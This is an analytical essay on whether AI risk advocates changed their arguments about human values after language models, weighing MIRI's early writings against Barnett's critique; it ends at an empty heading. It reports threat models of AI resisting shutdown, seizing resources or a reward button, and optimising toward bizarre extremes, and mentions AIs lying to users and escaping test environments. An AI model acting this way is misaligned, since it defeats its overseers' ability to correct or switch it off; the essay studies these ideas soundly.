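# Have AI risk advocates moved their own goalposts?

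## The accusation and how it can be checked

For more than twenty years, some researchers and writers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence poses a serious chance of catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. This report calls them risk advocates, whatever odds or remedy each of them favors. Skeptics, many of them AI researchers too, doubt the argument for catastrophe or its urgency, though some of them expect very capable AI. Each camp accuses the other of moving the goalposts, which means quietly replacing a test with a different one after seeing the result. Risk advocates say that skeptics raise the bar for "real" intelligence whenever an AI clears it. Skeptics say that risk advocates rewrote their predictions when AI systems turned out differently. Both accusations concern what particular people wrote and when, and many of the texts are still online, so readers can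 check.

### The argument for catastrophe

*The Problem*, a 2025 introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where several of the disputed ideas developed, gives a short version of the argument. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a person can do. Progress need not stop there, since computers already beat brains on speed and memory, and developers can keep adding hardware. The likely next step is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

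When MIRI says that a system has a goal, it means only that the system keeps steering toward an outcome when obstacles come up. Any system that can finish long, difficult projects has to do this. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever the opponent interferes but keeps trying to win. According to MIRI, developers can't reliably choose which goal a powerful system ends up with. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources. So an AI with the wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and take power from people, and a sufficiently capable one would succeed.

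Researchers use *alignment* to mean getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in soon and forcefully. Many people who take the argument seriously give much lower odds. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the argument the Problem of Power-Seeking and stress that it holds only "under certain assumptions". Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, broke the case into numbered steps to look for flaws. The first step is that any given superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed. She lists three reasons: goal-directed behavior is valuable, training may produce it by accident, and a system with a little of it may drift toward more.

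An older version of the argument had an extra element. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, summarized that version in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). In his summary, someone builds an AI about as smart as a person. Very soon afterward, perhaps because the AI can improve its own code, a radically smarter system exists. Its makers have given it a goal that looked harmless, such as producing as many paperclips as possible, and it pursues that goal by seizing resources and disabling anyone who might switch it off. The paperclip story illustrates the claim that most goals have bad consequences when a very competent agent pursues them. Garfinkel added that nobody offers the story as a realistic forecast. Several of the goalpost charges concern two parts of this older version: the sudden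 leap and the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal.

### What language models are, and why they became the test

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It uses a neural network, a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given the start of a passage, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next in a real document, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The adjustments are meant to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is almost zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0.

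From trillions of tokens of books, websites and code, the network learns grammar, facts, and a good deal about what people approve and disapprove of, because these help it predict what people write. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the passage, and runs again. Developers then train the network further on model answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results. This second stage turns a predictor of documents into an assistant like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Programmers do not write out rules for what counts as a helpful or decent reply at any stage, and MIRI therefore says that developers "grow" modern AI rather than design it.

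Many of the disputed texts predate today's AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom began working out the argument in detail in the 2000s, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. They were writing about a hypothetical machine that someone would somehow have to give a goal. Garfinkel recalled that the book's chapter on giving values to an AI has only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by reward, which by 2020 was central to building advanced systems.

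Later, anyone could ask a language model in ordinary English whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a sensible answer. Matthew Barnett, a researcher and critic of MIRI, argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that MIRI's writers should treat this as evidence about the old claims. He quoted one of them, Rob Bensinger, conceding that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such language ability so early.

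People disagree about whether language models are a fair test. MIRI holds that an AI can give its developers the answers they want on an ethics exam without having human values, and that many of the worst problems will not appear until systems are far more powerful. If MIRI is right, good behavior from today's models is weaker evidence than it seems. Without settling that dispute, a reader can still check whether a person who makes this argument now also made it before language models arrived.

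### Who is arguing

Yudkowsky is the central figure among the risk advocates. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarizes their position. Bostrom's book brought the argument to a much wider audience. Paul Christiano, who led alignment work on language models at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, shares the worry about misaligned AI but has long disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it would come about. He expects gradual change. Garfinkel cited him as thinking it really unlikely that the world economy would suddenly jump to a year of 50 percent growth.

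On the question of sudden jumps, Christiano is therefore closer to Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky about it in 2008 and who doubts much of the rest of the case as well. The other critics have little in common with one another:

- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that language models are unreliable and that deep learning alone will not fix them, yet he has campaigned for strict regulation of AI.
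- Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that language models lead to human-level AI and has dismissed fears of extinction.
- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI matters a great deal and expects it to spread through the economy at roughly the pace of earlier technologies.
- Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works toward automating human labor. They expect very powerful AI and reject the argument that it will probably kill everyone.

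Several people fit neither camp. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing, but in the same conversation he raised major objections to its founding arguments. He was more sympathetic to some newer arguments, but complained that they amounted to a couple of blog posts. Grace drew up her list of holes in the case while promoting a version of it herself. The philosopher Dan Williams counts himself and Narayanan among what he calls responsible skeptics, yet he concedes a lot to the other side in the title of his essay, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026).

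Even within MIRI, people hold different views. Barnett, who criticizes Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger together, acknowledged in a footnote that they are separate people with their own nuanced views.

### The charges

Critics say that risk advocates used to predict that AI would fail to understand what people want and, once language models plainly did understand it, began to say that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care. They say that advocates forecast an abrupt leap to superintelligence and kept their conclusion when capabilities rose step by step instead. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, add that no AI behavior seems able to count against the theory. Critics also complain about alarms that came and went. They say that advocates greet one experiment after another as the decisive wake-up call. OpenAI held back GPT-2, and Anthropic held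 back Claude Mythos, as too dangerous for a normal release. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause work on anything stronger than GPT-4, but stronger systems were built and no catastrophe followed. Forecasters pushed back their dates. Risk advocates, in turn, charge that skeptics named conditions under which they would start to worry, and then did not worry when those conditions were met.

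The blogger Scott Alexander made a well-known version of that last charge in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024). He went through tests that people had once proposed for true intelligence, such as holding a human-seeming conversation or winning at chess, and noted that people stopped accepting each one soon after a machine passed it. He thought the same was happening with signs of danger. He wrote that in 2010 people would have recognized an AI as dangerous if it lied to users, edited its own code, or hacked its way out of a test environment. By 2024 AI systems had done some version of each, and nobody was much impressed.

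### Five questions

In everyday use, the phrase describes someone who demands a piece of evidence, gets it, and demands another. Failed predictions need covering too, so a slightly wider definition works better here. A speaker moves the goalposts when they replace a criterion they had stated, after events have met or failed it, without saying so, in order to keep the same conclusion. Five questions break that down:

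1. Did anyone state the criterion beforehand? There has to be a dated text naming an observation that would count. A general tone of alarm, or of scorn, is not a criterion.
2. Was it this speaker who stated it? Signing a letter or endorsing someone else's test is enough. Belonging to the same movement is not.
3. Did events meet it or fail it? This depends on the original wording, and sometimes the answer is "partly".
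4. Did the speaker drop or replace it? Someone who keeps the criterion and gives up the conclusion has changed their mind, which is what a criterion is for.
5. Did the speaker admit the change?

Yudkowsky gave a good defense of the fifth question in *Logical Rudeness* (2010), where he complained about opponents who switch to a second argument when their first is in trouble, then return to the first when the second is in trouble. He had met someone who saw no need to work on making AI safe because all AIs would automatically be ethical. Under pressure, the same person said that making AI safe was clearly too hard. Yudkowsky also objected to people who quietly weaken a claim, and to people who offer a reason that was never their main one, so that refuting it doesn't change their position. Of his own claims he wrote, "if I have to withdraw it I'll do so as a visible concession", which is a reasonable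 standard for him and for everyone else.

The definition includes a motive ("in order to keep the same conclusion"), but the questions leave it out because people rarely record their motives, and they do forget what they wrote ten years ago. When the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no, goalpost moving is the most likely explanation, but not certain.

Making a wrong forecast is also different from moving a goalpost. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. The forecast was badly wrong, but whether any of those forecasters moved a goalpost depends on what they said afterward.

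In an invented case, an engineer named Vera warns that the dam above her town is unsafe. In March she writes to the local paper that she will withdraw the warning if the dam gets through the spring flood without leaking. The flood comes and the dam doesn't leak. In June she writes that the dam is as dangerous as ever and that the real test was always going to be the autumn storms. The March letter answers the first two questions, since it states a criterion and she chose it herself. Vera moved the goalposts when she replaced that criterion after it was met, and the word "always" hides the change. She is now a less credible guide to the dam, but it may still be about to burst, and the town still needs someone to inspect it.

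Suppose instead that in June Vera had written: "I told you the spring flood would settle this. I chose badly. I have since found a crack above the spring waterline, so the flood never reached it, and I now think the autumn storms are the test." This revision is honest. The answer to the fifth question is yes, and others can check her reason by looking for the crack. Dropping a test can be the right response to learning something about it. Alexander allows for this in the case of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. One sensible reaction was to conclude that chess had been a poor measure of intelligence. But even honest revisions can become too frequent. If Vera announced a new test every season and apologized each time, she would never fit the definition, but the town would be right to stop planning around her tests.

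Or suppose that the March letter specified a flood of at least four meters, the newspaper's headline left out the number, and the water rose to three. When Vera points this out, she is clarifying. The flood never met her criterion, so the answer to the third question is no. Her clarification is convincing because the March letter includes the four-meter figure. If she could offer only her own recollection of what she had meant, readers couldn't tell whether she was clarifying or retreating. The argument between Barnett and MIRI over human values is largely of this kind. The MIRI writers reply that they had always been talking about what an AI cares about, and Barnett answers by quoting what they published.

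Finally, suppose Vera accepts the result and says no more, and in June a different engineer, Omar, who never endorsed her test, says the autumn storms are the danger. No individual has changed their story, as the second question shows, though a townsman could complain that "the dam people" have. Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) describes a roughly similar change. The case in *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in capability, while the later case that Christiano and Grace promoted kept the alignment problem and dropped the jump. The public argument for worrying about AI had shifted, but that alone does not show whether Bostrom, Christiano or Grace had changed position. If Omar had instead spent the spring citing Vera's letter as proof that the worriers had staked their reputations, he would have endorsed her test, and its result would apply to him too.

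## What risk advocates wrote about human values before language models

Someone who warns that an AI "won't get human values right" may be talking about any of three things. *Value understanding* is an AI's ability to predict what people want or would approve of. *Value specification* is producing a usable function or procedure that ranks outcomes by how good they are. *Value motivation* means that an AI acts on human values because those are its goals. A con artist who uses his knowledge of a victim's hopes to rob her has understanding without motivation. Barnett's 2023 case against MIRI depends on which of these problems MIRI's writers had called hard, and they wrote a good deal about all three between 2007 and 2017.

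### The mother and the Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, published on November 24, 2007, Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't accept English, so you hold up her photograph to identify her and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far from the center, so the pump is unlikely to reset.

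You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a second-story window and break her neck. Each rule you add still allows other bad outcomes, because you wanted more than to get her away from the building. You also wanted her alive, unburned and not traumatized. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though probably not the death of a stranger.

Yudkowsky stated this idea, *complexity of value*, in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. Some finite program would reproduce every judgment you would make about your mother's rescue, but it would be long, and a powerful device may sacrifice whatever you leave out. He concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

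That is a claim about specification. The pump has no mind, so the story can't show what a clever AI would understand. Toward the end, Yudkowsky also wrote about motivation, saying that a safe genie must "share the same values that led you to make the wish". Some readers later took the essay as a forecast that AI would fail to grasp what people want. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a May 2024 note, and the 2007 text supports him on that point.

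Other MIRI writing from the period is less careful. *Value is complex and fragile*, a chapter of an online introduction by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, retells the Outcome Pump story. Just before the story, Muehlhauser wrote that a mind that did not evolve alongside ours "wouldn't know what not to do." His example was a cake recipe, which doesn't list squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas as things to leave out. Taken literally, the quoted sentence is about understanding, but the Outcome Pump story suggests he was thinking of instructions and goals, and a reader could reasonably take it either way.

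### Smiling faces

The next text grew out of a quarrel with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 had proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then wiring what they learned into smarter machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. Hibbard thought it absurd that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

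In *Magical Categories* (August 24, 2008), Yudkowsky answered with a story that he admitted might not be true. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It performs perfectly on photographs they had held back for testing, then fails in the Pentagon's trials. The tank pictures had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize clouds.

He supported the story with a calculation. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" sorts every possible image into yes or no, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. However many labeled photographs you supply, a vast number of concepts fit all of them, and those concepts differ on whether a molecular smiley face is a smile. Which concept the machine learns depends on how it generalizes, and its makers may generalize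 differently.

Yudkowsky then supposed that Hibbard's machine had learned exactly the right concept of a human smile. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful, it could get far more by wiring faces into permanent smiles and mass-producing copies. He later called this pattern *edge instantiation*. The outcome that scores highest on a stated goal tends to be a bizarre extreme, because maximizing the score sacrifices whatever it doesn't count, which here is everything about people except their smiles.

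The most disputed sentence in the essay is Yudkowsky's claim that novices think the task is to force an AI to obey, but "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". ("Friendly AI" was his name for AI that is safe and good for humanity.) He meant conveying the boundaries of ideas like "good", which no set of training examples can fully specify. Read alone, the sentence suggests that conveying the idea is harder than making the AI care about it. In context it is more ambiguous, because Hibbard planned to use the learned category as the machine's goal, so communicating the idea also meant getting it into whatever part of the machine set its goals.

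The comments under the essay help to clarify how well Yudkowsky thought an AI would understand human morality. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued there that a superintelligent machine "will form good models of what we consider to be right and wrong", because people talk about morality constantly and predicting them requires understanding it. Legg added that the machine need not adopt this morality as its goal. Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He wrote that an unfriendly AI's models of human moral reasoning would be "highly empirically accurate and well-calibrated" to the extent that the AI was intelligent. He also expected a "moderately strong" AI to form the category of things that some humans approve of.

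In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a smart AI to be good at understanding human values in the ordinary sense, but he doubted that an unfriendly one would ever work out what people would endorse with full information and time to reflect, which is what he meant by morality. He argued that an AI that wanted to manipulate people would study what they can be brought to think is right, and would never investigate what they would endorse on reflection. Similarly, if Bob believes that a locked safe contains a diamond, you can predict his behavior from that belief without knowing whether the diamond exists.

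### The genie that knows

In 2012 Gary Marcus repeated one of these scenarios in *The New Yorker*, writing that a computer told to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thought such a machine could never become dangerous. If it couldn't tell pleasure as people mean it from a forced drip, it would misunderstand too much else about the world.

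Bensinger replied on September 6, 2013, in an essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He wrote that a superintelligence would understand our wishes better than we do, but its goals would come from an earlier and simpler program, the "seed AI", written by people who understood human values badly. They could try ordering the seed to become friendly once it was smart enough, but they would have to put some test of friendliness into code. If the test were slightly wrong, the mature system would pursue the wrong thing. It would know that its makers regretted the mistake, but nothing in its goals would make it fix it.

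The title leaves out Bensinger's other claim, that understanding human values would be hard for the early system whose design would matter most. His first objection to simply telling an AI to do what we mean was, "You have to actually code the seed AI to understand what we mean." He said that this kind of linguistic competence was neither easy nor solved. He also thought it easy to reward a machine for becoming smarter and hard to reward it for giving better answers to ethical dilemmas. Replying to a reader under *Magical Categories*, he granted that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand human values, but said that an AI might be able to program AIs smarter than itself and still be "too dumb to understand human values".

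Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar passage, in which the whole difficulty is the AI's motivation. An AI whose final goal is to make us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. Bostrom wrote that it "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant". But what we meant matters to the AI only as far as knowing it helps achieve that goal.

Readers still disagree about what Bostrom implied for earlier systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *varieties of doom* distinguished the AI as an "embryo", early in training, from the finished superintelligence. The commenter read Bostrom as stating outright that the finished system would understand us, and as implying that the embryo would not. That inference is reasonable because elsewhere in the book Bostrom assumed that an AI would come to understand its developers' intentions easily only late in its development.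 He warned developers against waiting until then to give it its values, since by that point it might resist any change to its goals.

### Loosemore's contradiction

Bensinger did not persuade Loosemore, who turned his own objection into a charge of logical incoherence in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Suppose the AI decides to put people on a dopamine drip, and its programmers tell it that a design error caused that decision. The doomsday story works only if the AI answers, in effect, "I don't care." Loosemore said that such a machine must treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But any superintelligence, he argued, would know that its reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts have fuzzy edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut long searches short. It would therefore believe both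 that it makes mistakes and that it must act as if it doesn't. Loosemore expected it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

He blamed the whole problem on one kind of design, in which an AI reasons with explicit logical statements and maximizes a score. He preferred systems in which huge numbers of simple units settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as brains and neural networks do. He thought context would shape such a system's goals as much as its beliefs. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as generally intelligent systems of this second kind, and said there were none of the first.

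Loosemore also discussed Yudkowsky's response to an obvious fix, having the AI check its plans with its programmers. In 2011, Yudkowsky had called checking code an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to do it. Loosemore asked why an AI that was supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone before it had checked. That's a good question about such a design, because Yudkowsky's warning applies more to an AI that maximizes approval than to one that has to ask permission first.

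The most direct reply to Loosemore's paper appeared in a LessWrong thread, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* A commenter there said that Yudkowsky believed no such doctrine. In the commenter's account, the AI would listen to the protests, understand them, and learn that its programmers considered its goal a mistake. It would still behave the same way, because it was built to make people happy, not to want what its programmers wanted. A second commenter suggested that Loosemore was really objecting to the infallibility of goals. An AI can doubt every belief it has about how to reach a goal without having any standard for judging the goal itself wrong.

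This answers the charge of contradiction, because "My makers wrote down the wrong goal" and "this plan achieves the goal I have" can both be true. Loosemore replied that Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's targets, had accepted in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. Later in the thread he made a different and better argument. He agreed that some planning systems would behave in the crazy ways the scenarios describe, but he didn't worry about them because, he argued, a system that made such blunders throughout its development "would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity". That is an empirical bet that competence and sensible goals develop together, and pointing out that the genie doesn't care does not refute it. Loosemore also became more cautious about the outcome. The AI makes itself safe in the abstract of his 2014 paper,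 but only "(probably) safer" in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version he posted on LessWrong.

### From cancer cures to the broom

MIRI's most direct treatment of the subject was Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*, published on January 29, 2015. Soares considered a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, whose instructions might not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarized the problem, such a machine would follow its program, which might be a poor match for what people intended. Soares then discussed how a system might learn what to value, including from labeled examples, and listed the open problems. By 2015 MIRI treated learning from data as a possible way to specify values, which is in tension with Yudkowsky's insistence in 2008 that researchers had to step outside that whole approach.

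Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's research plan from the same period, has a separate section called "Value Specification". A year later, Taylor and colleagues at MIRI (2016) wrote about asking a machine to cure Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They suggested that many of the dangers in Bostrom's book might shrink if researchers could formalize that phrase, so they clearly thought specification accounted for a large share of the danger. Attempts so far had usually produced functions that rewarded unintended behavior.

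In a 2017 talk at Google, Soares used the example of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares gave the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, which omits most of what Mickey wants. A fuller score would subtract 10 for a flooded workshop and 1,000 for a death, and include many other terms.

Even with this modest goal, the broom has no reason to stop pouring, because it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the chance at 99 percent, one more bucket may slightly raise that chance and therefore its expected score. Switching the broom off would lower its expected score, so it also has a reason to stop Mickey from reaching the switch. Both problems come from the score and the instruction to maximize it, so Soares could make his point without supposing that the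 broom misunderstood Mickey.

### Faces and preferences

Ben Garfinkel raised a simpler objection to the classic arguments. Nobody can write down the rules for recognizing a face, yet programs learn to do it from examples. Programs might learn preferences the same way, even if preferences are too complex for a programmer to write down as rules. The objection matters because much of the early writing moves quickly from "you can't write it all down" to "you can't safely ask for it". It also explains why Garfinkel found it striking that Bostrom's chapter on giving an AI values said so little about learning from reward.

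Readers of *Magical Categories* had made much the same complaint. One argued that people learn what a tank is, so machines could too, and called the rest an engineering challenge. Another said Yudkowsky's argument implied that neural networks can never work, when they often do.

Yudkowsky's side had two answers, both older than Garfinkel's question. First, a program that learns from human approval learns what makes people say yes, and Yudkowsky pointed out that people also say yes to cocaine and to persuasive arguments with hidden flaws. The second answer follows from the smiley-face example. A face recognizer's rare mistakes do little harm because nothing is searching for the odd images that fool it. An AI whose goal is to maximize a learned score would search for exactly those cases. These are serious reasons to doubt that a learned preference is safe to maximize. But they don't support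 the simpler argument that human preferences are too complicated to get into a machine at all, and Garfinkel was right to question it.

### Which problem each author called hard

| Author and date | Would an AI understand what people want? | What the author called hard |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Not discussed | Specification, and a genie that shares our values |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes, well enough to predict and manipulate them | Specification through training examples |
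| Bensinger, 2013 | A superintelligence would; the seed AI might not | All three, for the seed AI |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A superintelligence may | Motivation, which developers must settle early |
| Soares, 2015 | Not the main issue | Specification, including by learning |
| Soares, 2017 | Not the main issue | Specification, and limits on maximizing |

Most of these texts do not distinguish specifying an AI's values from motivating it to act on them, because their writers usually pictured an AI whose goal was a function in its code. If you wrote the right function and installed it, the AI would pursue the right outcomes. A writer who held this view could call specification the hard part and later say, without feeling inconsistent, that the worry had always been what the AI would care about. A critic could sincerely read the same words as a claim that no one would manage to produce a good description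 of human values.

These writings are unclear mainly about when an AI would come to understand people. Yudkowsky in 2008, Bensinger and Bostrom all allowed that a superintelligence could understand people very well. Bensinger doubted that the systems leading up to it would, and Bostrom seems to have doubted it too, but Yudkowsky expected at least some of that understanding from a moderately strong AI. None of them said by what level of ability an AI should be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones, or what they would conclude if an AI could do so early.

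## Whether language models proved those writings wrong

People make two different accusations about MIRI's early essays on human values. The cruder one is that MIRI predicted AI would fail to understand what people want, and that ChatGPT proved this wrong. Barnett made a subtler one in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He agreed that MIRI's writers had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, but argued that they had also called specifying those values hard, and that GPT-4 suggests it is easier than they thought. Readers confused the two accusations so often that he later added a note at the top asking them, above all, not to conclude that he was making the cruder one.

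### The cruder charge

Critics who make the cruder charge usually cite *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky's 2007 story about the Outcome Pump, a device that gets a mother out of a burning building by blowing her up. A chatbot asked for help will talk about carrying her to safety, so if the story was a forecast about AI, it was wrong.

In early 2024, Yudkowsky replied that critics had misunderstood both the story and the larger argument it belonged to. Superintelligences, he wrote, "were always going to know everything relevant about the complexities of human preference". The larger argument was about whether it is easy to make them care. The story makes a narrower point about how much information a system's preferences must contain before you could give it enormous power and like the result. He guessed a few tens of thousands of bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no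 question, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. For his purposes, he considered anything between a hundred bits and a billion about the same problem.

Yudkowsky also said he made no claim in the essay about how hard it is to put the information in. As far as the essay shows, people could type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers, but the answers have to go into the right place. He compared this to David Hume's distinction between *is* and *ought*. A system has beliefs about the world and preferences about how the world should turn out, and you can perfect its beliefs without changing its preferences. By 2024 his example of a mother in a fire had become a grandmother, and a system needs only beliefs to predict what people would say about her. He said that if asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could do that as well as today's language models, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes".

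He left open what language models do show about alignment, which he thought deserved its own post. But he believes that people who conclude alignment is hugely easy are mistaken. In the May 2024 note on the original essay, Yudkowsky added that if he had been writing about what AIs can't do, he would have used an AI as his main example.

The number of bits matters less than it seems to. A system with random preferences would almost certainly not share yours, even if specifying them took only 100 yes-or-no answers instead of 13,333, because 100 answers allow about 10^30 combinations. Developers with no control over what an AI wants would therefore miss simple values as well as complicated ones, while 13,333 bits may be no trouble for developers with excellent control. Complexity makes the task harder only if control gets worse as the target gets more complicated. Yudkowsky believes that it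 does, but the 2007 story doesn't show this.

The crude version of the charge fails against Yudkowsky on the first of the five questions, whether anyone stated the criterion beforehand. He never wrote that an AI's understanding of ordinary human wishes would count against him, and in his 2008 exchange with Shane Legg he expected even a "moderately strong" AI to understand a good deal about them. On the second question, the closest statements came from other people. Language models count against a literal reading of Muehlhauser's remark that an alien mind "wouldn't know what not to do". Bensinger said only that an early AI might be too dumb to understand human values, which is compatible with either outcome. Neither offered his remark as a test, so the fourth and fifth questions, about dropping a criterion and admitting it, do not apply.

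### Barnett's argument

Barnett's own case has four steps:

1. MIRI's writers said that value specification was hard, and gave this as a reason to expect alignment to be hard.
2. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and people can read its verdicts.
3. Judgment about as good as an ordinary person's is good enough.
4. MIRI's writers should therefore think alignment is easier than they used to.

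For the first step, Barnett used MIRI's own description of the problem, which is to distinguish valuable outcomes from the rest for an advanced AI. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). Soares wrote in a paper on value learning that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Barnett's best evidence is Soares's 2017 talk, the one with the enchanted broom. Soares said the critical work lay mostly in designing a process that learns the right objective and in connecting that objective properly to the part of the system that maximizes it.

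The second step depends on the difference between understanding values and specifying them. An AI that merely understands your values might lie to you about them or keep quiet. Solving value specification would give you a function you can use to evaluate how good any outcome is. Barnett thought GPT-4 was already close to this for outcomes that people can describe in text, and that later models would extend it to images and other media. He offered to bet against anyone who doubted that near-future systems would match people at telling valuable outcomes from worthless ones. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

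Barnett defended the third step by citing the 2007 essay, where Yudkowsky wrote about capturing "all the judgments you would make". Those judgments are in an ordinary person's brain, so Barnett saw no basis for demanding something wiser. He also pointed out that when Yudkowsky calls alignment lethally difficult, he is asking for an AI that almost certainly won't kill everybody, not one with exact human values.

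This third step is the weakest. When Barnett first explained value specification, he described it as finding a utility function "that can be optimized safely", but by the time he gets to GPT-4, the standard has become agreement with an average person. A judge can agree with an average person and still be unsafe to optimize. One that misjudged only one outcome in a million would be superb by human standards. But a powerful system that searches a trillion possible outcomes for the highest score would have about a million errors to choose from, and if some of them scored above every good outcome, it would pick one of those. Barnett himself lists this problem, known as edge instantiation or the smiley-face problem, as one of the two big difficulties that MIRI foresaw. The other was the complexity of human values. GPT-4 is strong evidence that a machine can capture that complexity, but much weaker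 evidence about what happens when something far more capable searches for the judge's mistakes.

Barnett could answer that nobody has to build a system that searches so hard, and he may be right. MIRI's writers sometimes thought so too, and wrote papers on limiting how hard a system pursues its goal. But then some of the safety would come from that limit rather than from the judge.

### What a good judge is worth

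After Barnett explained which function he meant, Bensinger rejected the first step of the argument. "I don't think MIRI ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem," he wrote, and he didn't expect such a function to solve much of it.

Another reply, in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, was that Barnett's idea seemed to come down to a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks what is good. Equally short code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. People have always had access to human moral judgment, and it has not solved alignment. Barnett's defenders thought this was a bad comparison because a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks the context, and could not keep up with a superintelligence, whereas a language model built into an AI could draw on everything the AI knows and check its plans as it forms them.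 They are right that this would be a big improvement on a phone call, but someone would still have to make the rest of the AI obey the language model's verdict.

In 2024, after Yudkowsky added his note, Barnett restated the argument to address that point. Suppose you have a function *V* that takes a description of the world and returns a number for how good it is. The instruction "care about human values" is enormously complicated because human values are complicated, while "care about what *V* returns" is short. If developers have *V*, they have replaced a hard target with an easy one, and the complexity of human values is no longer a reason to expect failure.

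Yudkowsky answered that nobody can put a function directly into an AI's motives. Something physical has to deliver the score, such as a person pressing a button. An AI that investigates what controls the button, he argued, will discover that it can get the score by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. He allowed that a perfect judge might simplify some approaches to alignment, but thought those approaches would still be infeasible because nobody knows how to aim an AI at any chosen goal. Barnett was more hopeful, arguing that checking work is usually easier than doing it and that developers can use simpler AI tools, without goals of their own, to help them supervise.

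By this stage they were arguing about whether people can supervise a machine smarter than themselves, a question that can't be settled from the old essays. Barnett's historical claim was narrower. He said that MIRI had described two hard problems, and that the first had turned out easier than described. Yudkowsky's button is an objection to relying on that progress, and doesn't show that MIRI never considered the first problem hard.

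### Understanding came first

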